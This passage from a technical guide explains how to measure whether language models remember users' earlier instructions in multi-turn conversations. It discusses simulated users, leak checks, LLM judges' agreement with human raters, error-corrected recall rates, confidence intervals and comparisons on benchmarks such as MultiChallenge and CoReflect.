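If the tested model asks, "Still no equations, right?", the simulator has no good answer, because "yes" repeats the rule and avoiding the question sounds strange. The question shows that the model was still using the rule, so the evaluator should measure the distance from that point, as with any other repetition of the rule.

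Evaluators should also report how many conversations they discarded for each model. If one model's replies often confuse the simulator, the remaining conversations may be its easier ones.

### Leak checks in MemPABench

MemPABench, which tests personal assistants, uses this kind of procedure on a large scale. Its simulated users show their preferences only by reacting to what the assistant does, because volunteering a preference would give away the answer.

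Li, Chen and colleagues begin by limiting what the simulator knows, giving it each fact about the task only at a particular step of the session. If the assistant asks for a fact before then, the simulated user promises to give it later. In the prompt, they also forbid the simulator to name a preference or react to something the assistant hasn't done. In the short sessions that test memory, they use a different prompt to tell the simulator that it has never spoken to the assistant before and to ban phrases such as "last time" and "as usual".

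The simulator, Gemini 3.8 Flash, writes each turn in separate blocks, one for the message and the others for private notes, for example on the assistant's factual errors. Only the message goes to the assistant, after two kinds of review. Simple rules flag private notes and the benchmark's vocabulary, such as "target setting". A second language model, Gemma 4 31B, checks that the simulated user is keeping to the task and not revealing information too soon. When a message contains text from the private notes or instructions, the simulator gets it back with a description of the problem. After three failed retries, the session is invalid.

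In the runs the researchers later audited, the rules rejected 43 drafts and 21,093 messages reached the assistant, a rejection rate of about one draft in 500.

The audit searched the simulated users' 48,754 sentences for leaks that the live checks had missed. A filter flagged suspicious sentences, and the researchers added a random sample of 450 that it had not flagged, along with sentences containing one frequent type of request. Claude Opus 5.5 read all 1,839 of these, and the researchers reviewed about 300 themselves. They found no leaks.

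Finding no leaks in a random sample of 450 sentences is good evidence that leaks were rare, but it doesn't rule them out. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.7% (3/450) at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 300 leaks among the roughly 47,700 sentences that the filter didn't flag.

The result also depends on how the researchers defined a leak. In 21 of the sentences, the user turned a reaction into a general request. Most asked the assistant to check with the user before messaging anyone else. MemPABench counts these as legitimate feedback because the assistant is supposed to learn from them. In a test where the user had given that rule in turn 1, the same sentence would be a leak.

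### How closely simulators resemble people

A simulator can follow its template without leaking and still behave unlike a real user. For CoReflect, Li and colleagues asked three graduate students to rate ten conversations each. The averages, each from 30 ratings, were 4.53 out of 5 for coherent intent and consistent goals, 4.27 for natural interaction and 4.10 for realistic, varied behaviour.

This is a small check. Li and colleagues report how well the students agreed, which suggests that all three rated the same conversations. If so, the 30 ratings cover only ten conversations. The students didn't compare these conversations with real ones, and the check didn't measure whether the simulator carried out each turn's intent. It supports the claim that the conversations read naturally, but not that real users would have said the same things.

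A direct comparison with people is much less favourable to simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which customers ask an AI agent to change flights, return goods and so on. The simulators and participants played the customers, and the main comparison used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

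Each simulator's overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of six parts. Four concern behaviour: style, the amount of information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeded and how the users rated it. For a behaviour that has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the similarity is:

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. That gives 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives about 7.

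The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Different groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues call the simulators an "easy mode" because they offer more information at the start and complain less when something goes wrong. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode, plus the order number if the customer has it. The person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

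The researchers also tried to fix the problem with a new prompt telling the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. In a test with GPT-5 mini on 50 of the tasks, the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The table shows some of the reasons.

| Measure, in percent | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11 | 44 | 28 |
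| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7 | 59 | 73 |
| Messages that change approach | 12 | 8 | 6 |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to reveal everything, but it also made it sound too uncertain and use even more dashes. Zhou and colleagues call this a small first experiment and don't conclude that prompts can't work. But it does show that evaluators shouldn't assume a prompt has made a simulator more realistic without measuring the result.

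Simulated users also behave differently from real users outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real people who wanted a chatbot's help with coding or writing. A language model described each user's behaviour, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions and measured how differently the real and simulated users were spread over the groups. On this measure, where 0 means no difference, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and the closest one on writing had trained on data that overlaps with the test.

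Most of the simulators behaved similarly, so testing with two of them may add little variety. But combining simulators with complementary behaviour brought the mix closer to real users.

The simulator can also be fine-tuned on human conversations. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with different simulators and had 283 people compare them. The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons, while the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. In a separate test on WildBench, adding personas and real opening messages to the role-playing simulator produced a better assistant, but not as good as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The study concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about which simulator gives the most accurate test.

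A simulator that writes like a person may still be bad at following a plan. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, scored almost the same as the best simulator on coding in the study by Mehri and colleagues (0.247 against 0.246). But it scored only 46.9 out of 100 in the customer-service study, and Zhou and colleagues think such specialised models struggle with complex role-playing instructions. A memory test needs a simulator that follows its template, so a fine-tuned model would need careful testing before it replaced a general one.

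### From customer service to memory tests

None of these comparisons between simulators and people measured whether a model remembered an earlier instruction, so applying them to recall tests is an inference. The likely errors would not all bias the results in the same direction.

If real users take more turns to finish than simulated users, the model has to remember their instructions for more turns, and a test with simulated users will overstate recall. A fixed number of turns reduces this problem. Simulated users may also state a preference more clearly than people do, which would again make the test too easy. An evaluator can avoid that by writing the target instruction the way a real user might type it, perhaps as half a sentence in a message about something else. But people who push back more often will repeat their instructions more often, so a test without complaints could understate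 how well the model does in practice.

The gap of 14.2 percentage points in customer service (77.8 minus 63.6) therefore can't be used to correct a recall rate. It has limits even within customer service, because the participants lived in the United States, mostly spoke English as their first language, and were playing customers rather than pursuing their own complaints.

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and for broad comparisons of models. They advise running the full comparison with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Evaluators should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. Agreement between several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one of them, but Zhou and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute for a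 human check when the claim is about real users. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it.

In a recall test, people could write only the turns that the simulator normally writes. The target instruction and the recall turn would keep their fixed wording, and each person would receive the same persona and intents, one turn at a time. Any difference in the recall rate beyond chance would come from how people write the turns in between.

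## Judging whether the model remembered

After the conversation, the evaluator has to decide whether the reply at the recall turn follows the target instruction. A rule in code can check the reply, a judge can answer a yes-or-no question about it, or a judge can rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5. A reply can fail by the first two methods even when the conversation gets 4 out of 5 by the third.

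### One reply, three scores

The model in the revised photosynthesis lesson might obey the ban on equations in every turn except turn 4, where it ends a clear summary with "6CO₂ + 6H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂".

| Method | What it checks | Result | Suitable target instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in code | Are there formulas on both sides of an arrow or equals sign? | Fail | Length limits, banned words, fixed formats, order of items |
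| Yes-or-no question | "Does the reply contain a chemical equation?" | Fail | Allergies, dislikes and other instructions that depend on meaning |
| 1 to 5 rating | How well did the model keep to the user's style throughout? | Probably 4 | Tone, level of detail and other matters of degree |

Checking replies with code takes few resources and always gives the same result for the same text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) describes IFEval, a benchmark built on instructions that code can check, such as a set length or a list of terms to avoid. Code could also check the five-sentence limit in Myung's study and the pharmacist's backwards timetable. But code matches text literally, so a search for arrows would fail a reply with a harmless arrow in a list of steps, and a search for the full balanced equation would miss an equation for one stage.

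To check a response against the nut allergy, a program would need a list of every ingredient made from nuts. A judge is more likely to recognize that frangipane contains almonds.

### Questions that need only the final reply

In MultiChallenge, a person finishes each test case by writing a yes-or-no question that the judge can answer from the model's final reply alone. For the dessert request, the question is whether any of the recipes contain nuts. The person who wrote it has already taken the girlfriend's allergy into account, so the judge doesn't need to know about her or the allergy.

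Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared this with a judge that received the whole conversation and general criteria for passing. The judge agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when given the questions, compared with 36% when given the raw conversation. In the two categories that test memory, agreement was 92.3% against 44.4% for standing instructions, and 94.6% against 37.5% for details the user had mentioned earlier.

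The judge given the raw conversation agreed with the human raters on only 36% of the replies. A judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them on about 77%, because the raters passed only about 23%. Of the 64% of replies on which the judge disagreed with the raters, good replies that it failed could account for at most about 23 percentage points. It must therefore have passed bad replies in at least about 41% of all cases.

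Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that the judge had the same weakness as the models it judged, since those models all scored below 50% on the benchmark. For example, a judge that overlooks a user's nut allergy will approve a response that recommends a pistachio tart.

This method requires someone to write a question for every item, and the judge has to be able to answer it. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues hold back items whose questions are too hard for current judges, which limits how difficult the benchmark can be.

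The paper counts "yes" as a pass, but in its published example, "yes, the recipes contain nuts" means the model failed. The question about equations has the same problem. A script that counts every "yes" as a pass would reverse both results, so the evaluator should store the passing answer with each question.

### The 2026 revision

A judge that agrees with human raters on one set of replies may not agree with them on replies from later models. When OpenAI tested its own models on MultiChallenge in 2025, it found that the default judge, GPT-4o, often scored replies wrongly. Replacing it with o3-mini, a reasoning model, raised GPT-4.1's score from 38.3% to 46.2% and GPT-4.1 nano's from 15.0% to 31.1%. If two judges' scores differ by 16 points on the same replies, at least one judge must be wrong on at least 8% of the replies, which is more than the roughly 6% disagreement in the original check.

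Scale AI, which created the benchmark, has since revised it. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that the team replaced the old judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised 54 of the 273 items, tightening the questions and removing cases in which more than one answer could reasonably count as correct. Agreement with human raters rose by more than 5 percentage points.

Gupta and Siegel credit the new judge with the gain but don't give the agreement before and after. If agreement had still been about 94% before the change, it would now be above 99%, so the old judge had probably become less reliable on newer models' replies. The leaderboard from Sirdeshmukh and colleagues dates both the new judge and the revised questions to 3 February 2026, so scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.

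### How many grades to use

Other research also favours yes-or-no scoring for clear requirements. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, reports that agreement between people and judges was about 20 percentage points higher with yes-or-no scoring than with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that human and LLM scores matched most closely on the 0 to 5 scale. Raters could give fractional scores, so the result is more useful for choosing a scale for tone or helpfulness than for yes-or-no checks, such as whether a recipe contains nuts.

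The research organisation RAND found that automatic graders were more accurate with a single rubric than with separate criteria, so breaking a judgment into more parts doesn't necessarily help. For a recall turn, one question about the target instruction is enough.

### CoReflect's six rubrics

CoReflect's judge first makes a short observation about each reply, then combines these observations into strengths and weaknesses of the whole conversation, and finally gives its ratings on the six rubrics. The first three rubrics below concern the task, and the other three concern the user.

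| Rubric | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Domain Conceptual Alignment | Keeping to the right subject and kind of task |
| Output Delivery Integrity | Delivering the complete result, with nothing cut off or corrupted |
| Functional Task Progression | Moving from understanding the task to a usable result |
| Anticipatory Flow Management | Pacing the conversation and suggesting next steps to suit the user |
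| Output Structure Fit | Using the format the user prefers or asked for |
| Sustained Style Adherence | Keeping the adapted style and respecting prohibitions across turns |

The ban on equations belongs under Sustained Style Adherence, and the backwards timetable under Output Structure Fit. The nut allergy has no obvious place, because it is neither a style nor a format.

A missing rubric can hide a failure even when the judge detects it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that had rubrics for scoring customer-facing AI agents on intent, brand voice and personalization, but none for keeping track of the conversation. In 113 of the 114 cases where the judge detected a problem with confirmations or tracking, it filed the problem under brand voice.

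### How a good rating can hide a recall failure

Even with the right rubric, a single failure has little effect on the score. The style rubric gives 5 for flawless adherence, 4 for "only one minor slip", and 3 if the style is inconsistent or the user has to correct it. CoReflect's conversations average 6.85 turns, so a model that fails only the recall turn has slipped in about one reply out of seven, which fits a 4.

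Consider an imaginary model that fails every recall turn but is otherwise perfect. It gets 4 for style and 5 on the other five rubrics, so its overall rating is:

(5 × 5 + 4) / 6 = 4.83

The best real model in CoReflect's final round scored 4.81. A model with a recall rate of zero could therefore come first.

Under the rubric, the judge decides whether ignoring an explicit request is minor, and one who decides it isn't might give 3 or less. A model with perfect recall could also get a 4 because of one long-winded reply in turn 2. The rating therefore can't be converted into a recall rate.

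The judge's notes on each reply could include whether the model remembered the earlier instruction, but later steps merge the notes. The latest version of the CoReflect paper, including its appendices, reports no separate score for recall turns. An evaluator who reuses CoReflect can keep its six ratings for general quality and add a yes-or-no question about the reply at the recall turn.

### How well CoReflect's judge agrees with people

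Li and colleagues checked the judge on 40 persona–scenario pairs, ten from each category. Three annotators rated the conversations from each of the three rounds, using the same rubrics as the judge.

| Round | Mean absolute error | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the judge's rating and the average human rating. If the annotators give 3, 4 and 4, their average is 3.67, so a judge that gives 5 is off by 1.33. By the third round, the judge was off by about half a point on average.

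*Quadratic weighted kappa* measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is calculated as if each rater gave each score as often as before, but to randomly chosen conversations. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the gap between scores is squared, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. Li and colleagues calculated kappa between the judge and each annotator, then averaged the three results.

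Suppose two raters each give half the conversations a 4 and half a 5. By chance they would differ by one point half the time. If they differ in 20% of conversations, kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60, close to CoReflect's final figure. Now suppose each rater gives 90% of the conversations a 5 and the rest a 4. By chance they would differ only 18% of the time, so if they differ in 10% of conversations, kappa is 0.44, even though they agree on the other 90%.

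The same formula gives a kappa of about 0.83 for MultiChallenge's original questions, where the judge and the human raters disagreed 6% of the time and each passed about 23% of responses. The two benchmarks involve different judgments, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result fits the evidence for asking narrow questions.

CoReflect improved on both measures, but the cause is less certain. The rubrics became more detailed after each round, but the conversations also changed, and some of the later ones may have been easier to rate.

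Li and colleagues also don't report how well the annotators agreed on these ratings, which would show how much room the judge had to improve. In a small check for *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two people rating the quality of 20 tasks reached a weighted kappa of 0.90. People may agree much less on a vaguer quality such as style, which would lower the limit for the judge.

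### Can judges recognise a forgotten preference?

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, October 2026) tests the judges themselves. Each of its 403 scenarios has a conversation, averaging about 27 turns, and two possible final replies. One reply uses the user's information properly, and the other contains a deliberate error. The judge labels each reply separately as correct, making too little use of the user's information, or using information that shouldn't apply.

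In one scenario, a user choosing a gym says several times that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy and has to avoid places with nuts. Later she asks whether her daughter could use the gym's nutrition station. The faulty reply calls it a "solid option for kids". A reader who has missed the allergy would see nothing wrong with that reply.

Two people judged 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models. The table gives percentages, with the two people's average in the last row.

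| Judge | Caught too little use | Caught wrong use | Rejected a good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |
| People | 94.4 | 56.3 | 5.5 |

The first column matters most for recall tests because it covers replies that ignore or violate a preference that still applies, though it is based on only 36 replies. People caught nearly all of these errors. Kimi K2.5 was the best of the models with published results, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good replies. Claude Opus 4.6 was also included, but its individual results are not public. Newer models may do better.

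People were much less reliable at spotting information that shouldn't have been used, and two of the models did better than they did. Human labels are therefore a safer standard for judging forgotten preferences than misapplied ones.

Across the full benchmark, the five models judged that 26.6% of the replies that used too little information had instead used information that didn't apply. Those replies would still fail a pass-or-fail test, so the recall rate wouldn't change. The error would matter more to an evaluator trying to find out why a model failed.

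In the published results, highlighting the relevant turns raised the judges' error detection by only 1.5 to 4 points. But when the turns stating the relevant preference were removed in a test on 50 scenarios, the judges rejected 67.6% of good replies, up from 12.4%. The judges needed the history, but they were often wrong about how it should affect the reply.

Liu and colleagues also had the models rate each reply from 1 to 5 for its use of the user's history. The good reply scored higher than the faulty one in only 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% were ties.

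These results don't contradict MultiChallenge, because the judges in PersEvalBench had to work out themselves which information mattered. In the gym scenario, an evaluator could ask, "Does the reply recommend the nutrition station without warning about nuts?" A judge could answer that from the reply alone. Liu and colleagues didn't test questions written for each scenario, so how much such questions would help is still unknown.

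### Checking a judge against human labels

A judge can be too lenient or too strict. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's main error was to accept points that people rejected. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found the opposite, with judges stricter than human experts about whether research plans met the criteria. The evaluator therefore has to measure both kinds of error:

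1. Fix the judge model, its instructions, the question and the passing answer before looking at the results.
2. Draw a random sample of replies from every tested model and every control condition. Don't reuse replies that helped in writing the question.
3. Have two people label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. Record how often they agree, then settle the differences.
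4. Calculate the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of good replies it passes) and *specificity* (the share of bad replies it fails).
5. Read the disagreements. Ask the judge to quote the words that decided its verdict, and count a right verdict for a wrong reason as an error. *RankJudge* is similarly strict, giving a judge credit only if it picks the better of two conversations and also identifies the flawed turn and the type of flaw.
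6. If the errors are too frequent, rewrite the question or change the judge, then repeat the check on new replies.

The two error rates can also correct the recall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad replies, and the judge passes 95 of the good ones and fails 80 of the bad ones. It then passes 65% of 1,000 new replies. The corrected recall rate is:

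(0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

The 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%, which accounts for the limited number of both labels and replies. Assuming the judge makes no errors would give an interval of 62% to 68%, which excludes the corrected rate.

The number of labels needed depends on the judge. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge passes 90% of good replies, fails 70% of bad ones and passes 30% of replies overall. An interval narrower than 10 percentage points then requires about 200 labels, even with unlimited judged replies. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad replies, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

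The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors with every tested model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the results with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to show which model was better.

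The judge in that case could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity for Gemma added up to 1.09, where 1 is no better than guessing. Fiedler advises publishing both rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or differ between models.

The share retained, the measure that compares the recall turn with its two controls, is less sensitive to a faulty judge. If the judge's error rates are the same in all three conditions, they shift and shrink every pass rate in the same way, and this cancels out in the ratio. Labelling some replies from each condition shows whether the error rates are the same.

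## Calculating recall rates and comparing models

Once the judge has scored every recall turn, the evaluator can convert the verdicts into a percentage. Two models with the same percentage can still differ in what they remember and for how long. A small difference in percentage may be due to chance.

### One rate for each kind and distance

The evaluator calculates a separate recall rate for each kind of recall turn at each distance:

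recall rate = valid recall turns that pass / all valid recall turns

A recall turn is valid if the user stated the target instruction, nothing leaked it afterwards, and the conversation reached the recall turn. Conversations in which the model broke a standing instruction in its first reply belong in a separate count.

The figures below are for an invented model.

| Kind of recall turn | 3 turns after the instruction | 12 turns after |
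|---|---|---|
| Direct question about a fact | 98% | 95% |
| Request that depends on a preference | 80% | 62% |
| Request under a standing instruction | 90% | 55% |

If every cell has the same number of conversations, the overall rate is 80%. If three quarters of the conversations use the longer distance, the rate falls to 75.3% for the same model. An evaluator who asks only direct questions would report 96.5%.

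Publishing the results for each cell is therefore better than publishing a single total. Each cell also needs its own control conditions, because the share retained can't be calculated without them.

### Passing every time

A model can pass a recall turn once and fail it on the next attempt. Suppose model A has an 80% chance of passing any recall turn, while model B always passes the same 80% of them and always fails the rest. Running each conversation three times distinguishes them, because only model A's result on a given turn can change between runs.

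| | Average pass rate | Passes at least once in three | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

For a nut allergy, the last column matters most. Its values depend on the number of repeats (with five, model A's figure would be 32.8%), so every model needs the same number of repeats.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of how well models interpret scientific images, runs each task three times. Gemini 4 Carbon was right all three times on 103 of 161 tasks (64%), two more than GPT-6 Astra. Models that solved a similar number of tasks at least once differed much more in how consistently they solved them.

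To repeat a recall test, the evaluator can regenerate either the last reply alone or the whole conversation. Repeating the whole conversation also shows how differences in the model's earlier replies affect the result, which is closer to what a user would experience.

### How precise a rate of 80% is

If a model passes 80% of 953 independent conversations, the standard error is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 953) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

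The 95% confidence interval is about twice that on either side, or ±2.5 points.

CoReflect's 953 conversations aren't independent, though, because they share 30 personas, with about 32 conversations each. If one persona's preference is easy to forget, the model will tend to fail many of that persona's conversations. Let *n* be the number of conversations, *m* the number per persona, and ρ the correlation between the results of two conversations with the same persona. The effective sample size is then:

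*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, that gives 953 / 4.08, or about 234 conversations. The standard error doubles to 2.6 points, and the interval widens to ±5.1 points.

The assumed value of 0.1 would mean that recall rates vary between personas with a standard deviation of about 13 points. PersonaChatBench suggests that task success often varies less. Deng and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst user conditions in customer service averaged 9 points across 20 models. For GPT-6 Astra, however, two user types differed by 23 points (94.7% against 72.0%). In a recall test, the correlation could be higher still if each persona has one target instruction, as the pharmacist does, because every conversation with that persona then tests the same instruction.

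Adding scenarios for the same 30 personas helps little. With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample cannot exceed 300, however many conversations the evaluator runs. Spreading the same 953 conversations over 100 personas would raise the effective sample to about 514 and cut the standard error to 1.8 points.

The conversations also share 40 scenarios. If conversations with the same scenario also have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error with 30 personas rises to about 3.3 points.

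An evaluator can use a cluster bootstrap to estimate the effect of shared personas without knowing ρ. A program draws 30 personas at random from the 30 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the conversations for each persona drawn. It then recalculates the recall rate and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. The same method works for the difference between two models.

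### Comparing models on the same conversations

Models should face the same personas, scenarios and target instructions. Otherwise one of them may simply get easier cases. Using the same cases also makes the comparison more precise, because two models often pass and fail the same ones. Suppose model A passes 80% of the 953 conversations and model B passes 75%, divided as follows:

| | B passes | B fails |
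|---|---|---|
| A passes | 71% | 9% |
| A fails | 4% | 16% |

Only the 9% and the 4% say anything about which model is better. The standard error of the difference is:

√((0.09 + 0.04 − (0.09 − 0.04)²) / 953) = 1.2 points

The difference is therefore 5 ± 2.3 points. If each model had faced its own set of 953 conversations, it would be 5 ± 3.7. (Both figures ignore the shared personas.)

A narrow lead can mean little. In the TurnFlow tests by Chen and colleagues, Kimi K3 passed 292 of 490 scenarios and ANTH-O-4.6, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, passed 288. The results by category show that the two models must have had different results on at least 76 scenarios. The standard error of the difference is therefore at least 1.8 percentage points, more than twice the gap of 0.8 points.

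Replaying the user messages from one model's live test to another model would give both the same messages, but it could also change the second model's result. Chen and colleagues took cases in which one model passed and another failed, then gave the failing model the user messages written for the passing one. It passed in 45.8% of these cases. When they gave passing models the messages written for failing ones, 54.2% of passes became failures. Replaying a model's own earlier user messages changed only 3.6% of results.

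The presentation method can also shift every score. On 200 matched cases, the average pass rate was 36.5% with the live simulator and 43.5% with fixed templates that presented the same information.

### What the rise in MultiChallenge scores means

MultiChallenge's best score has almost doubled in less than two years.

| Date | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% |
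| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65.67% |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 75.52% ± 4.05 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.95% ± 4.16 |

The first score, from Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, isn't directly comparable with the others because it predates the February 2026 revision. But the best score has risen by 16 points since March, and most of that rise is probably real progress unless Scale AI has changed the test again. In March, Gupta and Siegel asked whether 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods, and Muse Spark passed it within weeks.

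The October leaders on the Scale Labs leaderboards were GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon (78.70 ± 5.30) and Muse Spark, which kept its April score. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues count one model as better than another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. All three intervals overlap, so by that rule the models share first place. No Claude Fable model is in the top three, which could mean that they scored lower or that none were entered.

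The published intervals don't all seem to measure the same thing, so comparing them requires care. In April, Kimi K2.5 scored 61.39 ± 0.46. If the 273 items are a sample of all the conversations the benchmark could have included, the interval should be about ±5.8. The much smaller published interval probably reflects only how much the score varied when the model repeated the same items, not how much it might change on new conversations.

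A model's settings can matter as much as its version. GPT-5.1 scored 63.41% in its "thinking" mode, which reasons before answering, and 51.23% in its "instant" mode. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with thinking at its maximum (37.15%) than without thinking (56.02%). The leaderboard includes no explanation for this drop, which is large enough to justify checking for technical faults, such as cut-off replies.

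The overall score also combines different abilities. Gemini 3 Pro reached 81.96% on inference memory, the category that includes the nut allergy. The best score on version editing, in which the model revises a document over several turns, was 57.50%, and the average was about 38.5%. Gupta and Siegel found that models had improved most on inference memory and instruction retention. For measuring recall, those two categories are more useful than the total, but they have fewer items. With 113 items, a score of 82% has a margin of error of about ±7 points.

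### A Gemini model in first place

CoReflect's third round produced these ratings out of 5:

| Model | Task completion | Personalisation | Style adherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.81 | 4.80 | 4.79 | 4.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.60 | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.56 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 4.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.64 | 4.56 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Qwen3-Next | 4.42 | 4.68 | 4.70 | 4.55 |
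| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.20 | 4.46 | 4.57 | 4.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.94 | 4.55 | 4.61 | 4.25 |

Style adherence, one of the three personalisation rubrics, is the closest to a test of recall. The models differ by only 0.25 points on it but by 1.54 on Functional Task Progression, a task rubric, so the ranking depends much more on finishing tasks than on remembering preferences.

The order of second and third place is uncertain. The six rubric scores published for Gemini 2.5 Flash average 4.64, not 4.68, which would put it just behind Claude Sonnet 4. Either way, the difference between the two is about the size of the sampling error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 0.48 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

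Li and colleagues found that large and small models performed about the same in short conversations but differed in longer ones, where task completion fell more than personalisation. Keeping to a style may be easier for models than keeping track of a task. But a single failed recall turn barely changes a rating, so the smaller drop in personalisation is weak evidence that models remember individual preferences well in longer conversations.

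CoReflect comes from Google DeepMind, and Gemini models probably also played the users and judged the conversations. Judges can favour replies from their own model family, so the first place of Gemini 2.5 Pro needs outside confirmation. MultiChallenge gives a different order:

| Model | CoReflect | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.65 | 57.11% ± 0.81 (thinking) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.33 | 55.32% ± 1.47 (thinking) |
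| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.81 | 53.62% ± 1.32 |

This reversal doesn't prove that CoReflect's judge is biased. The benchmarks test different abilities, the models may have had different settings, and the MultiChallenge intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlap.

MultiChallenge's current judge is also Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a Gemini judge doesn't always rank Gemini first. But that judge checks each reply against a narrow question, which leaves less room for bias than a rating from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored below Claude Sonnet 4 on both benchmarks, and a bias towards Gemini can't explain a difference between two Claude models.

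CoReflect's ranking became more stable between the first and third rounds, with the average correlation between rankings from different subsets of the conversations rising from 0.68 to 0.92. This stability doesn't show that the ranking is accurate, because a judge with a constant bias would also produce a stable ranking.

A direct test would have a different judge rate the same conversations. If a Claude judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.20 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of 0.48, either judge could be favouring its own model family, so people would need to rate some of the same conversations. To check the simulator as well, the evaluator would have to run new conversations with a different simulator. Chen and colleagues did this for 100 TurnFlow scenarios, and no model's pass rate changed by more than 4 points.

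### Completing the task and meeting the user's needs

Deng and colleagues scored 20 models on completing the task and on meeting the needs users expressed in the conversation. The second score is closer to a measure of recall, though the distance between a need and the reply that should meet it varies. A need counts as 1 if the model meets it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives averages out of 100 across five domains for tasks and six for needs.

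| Model | Task success | Expressed needs | Rank on needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.53 | 86.72 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.57 | 84.72 | 8 |
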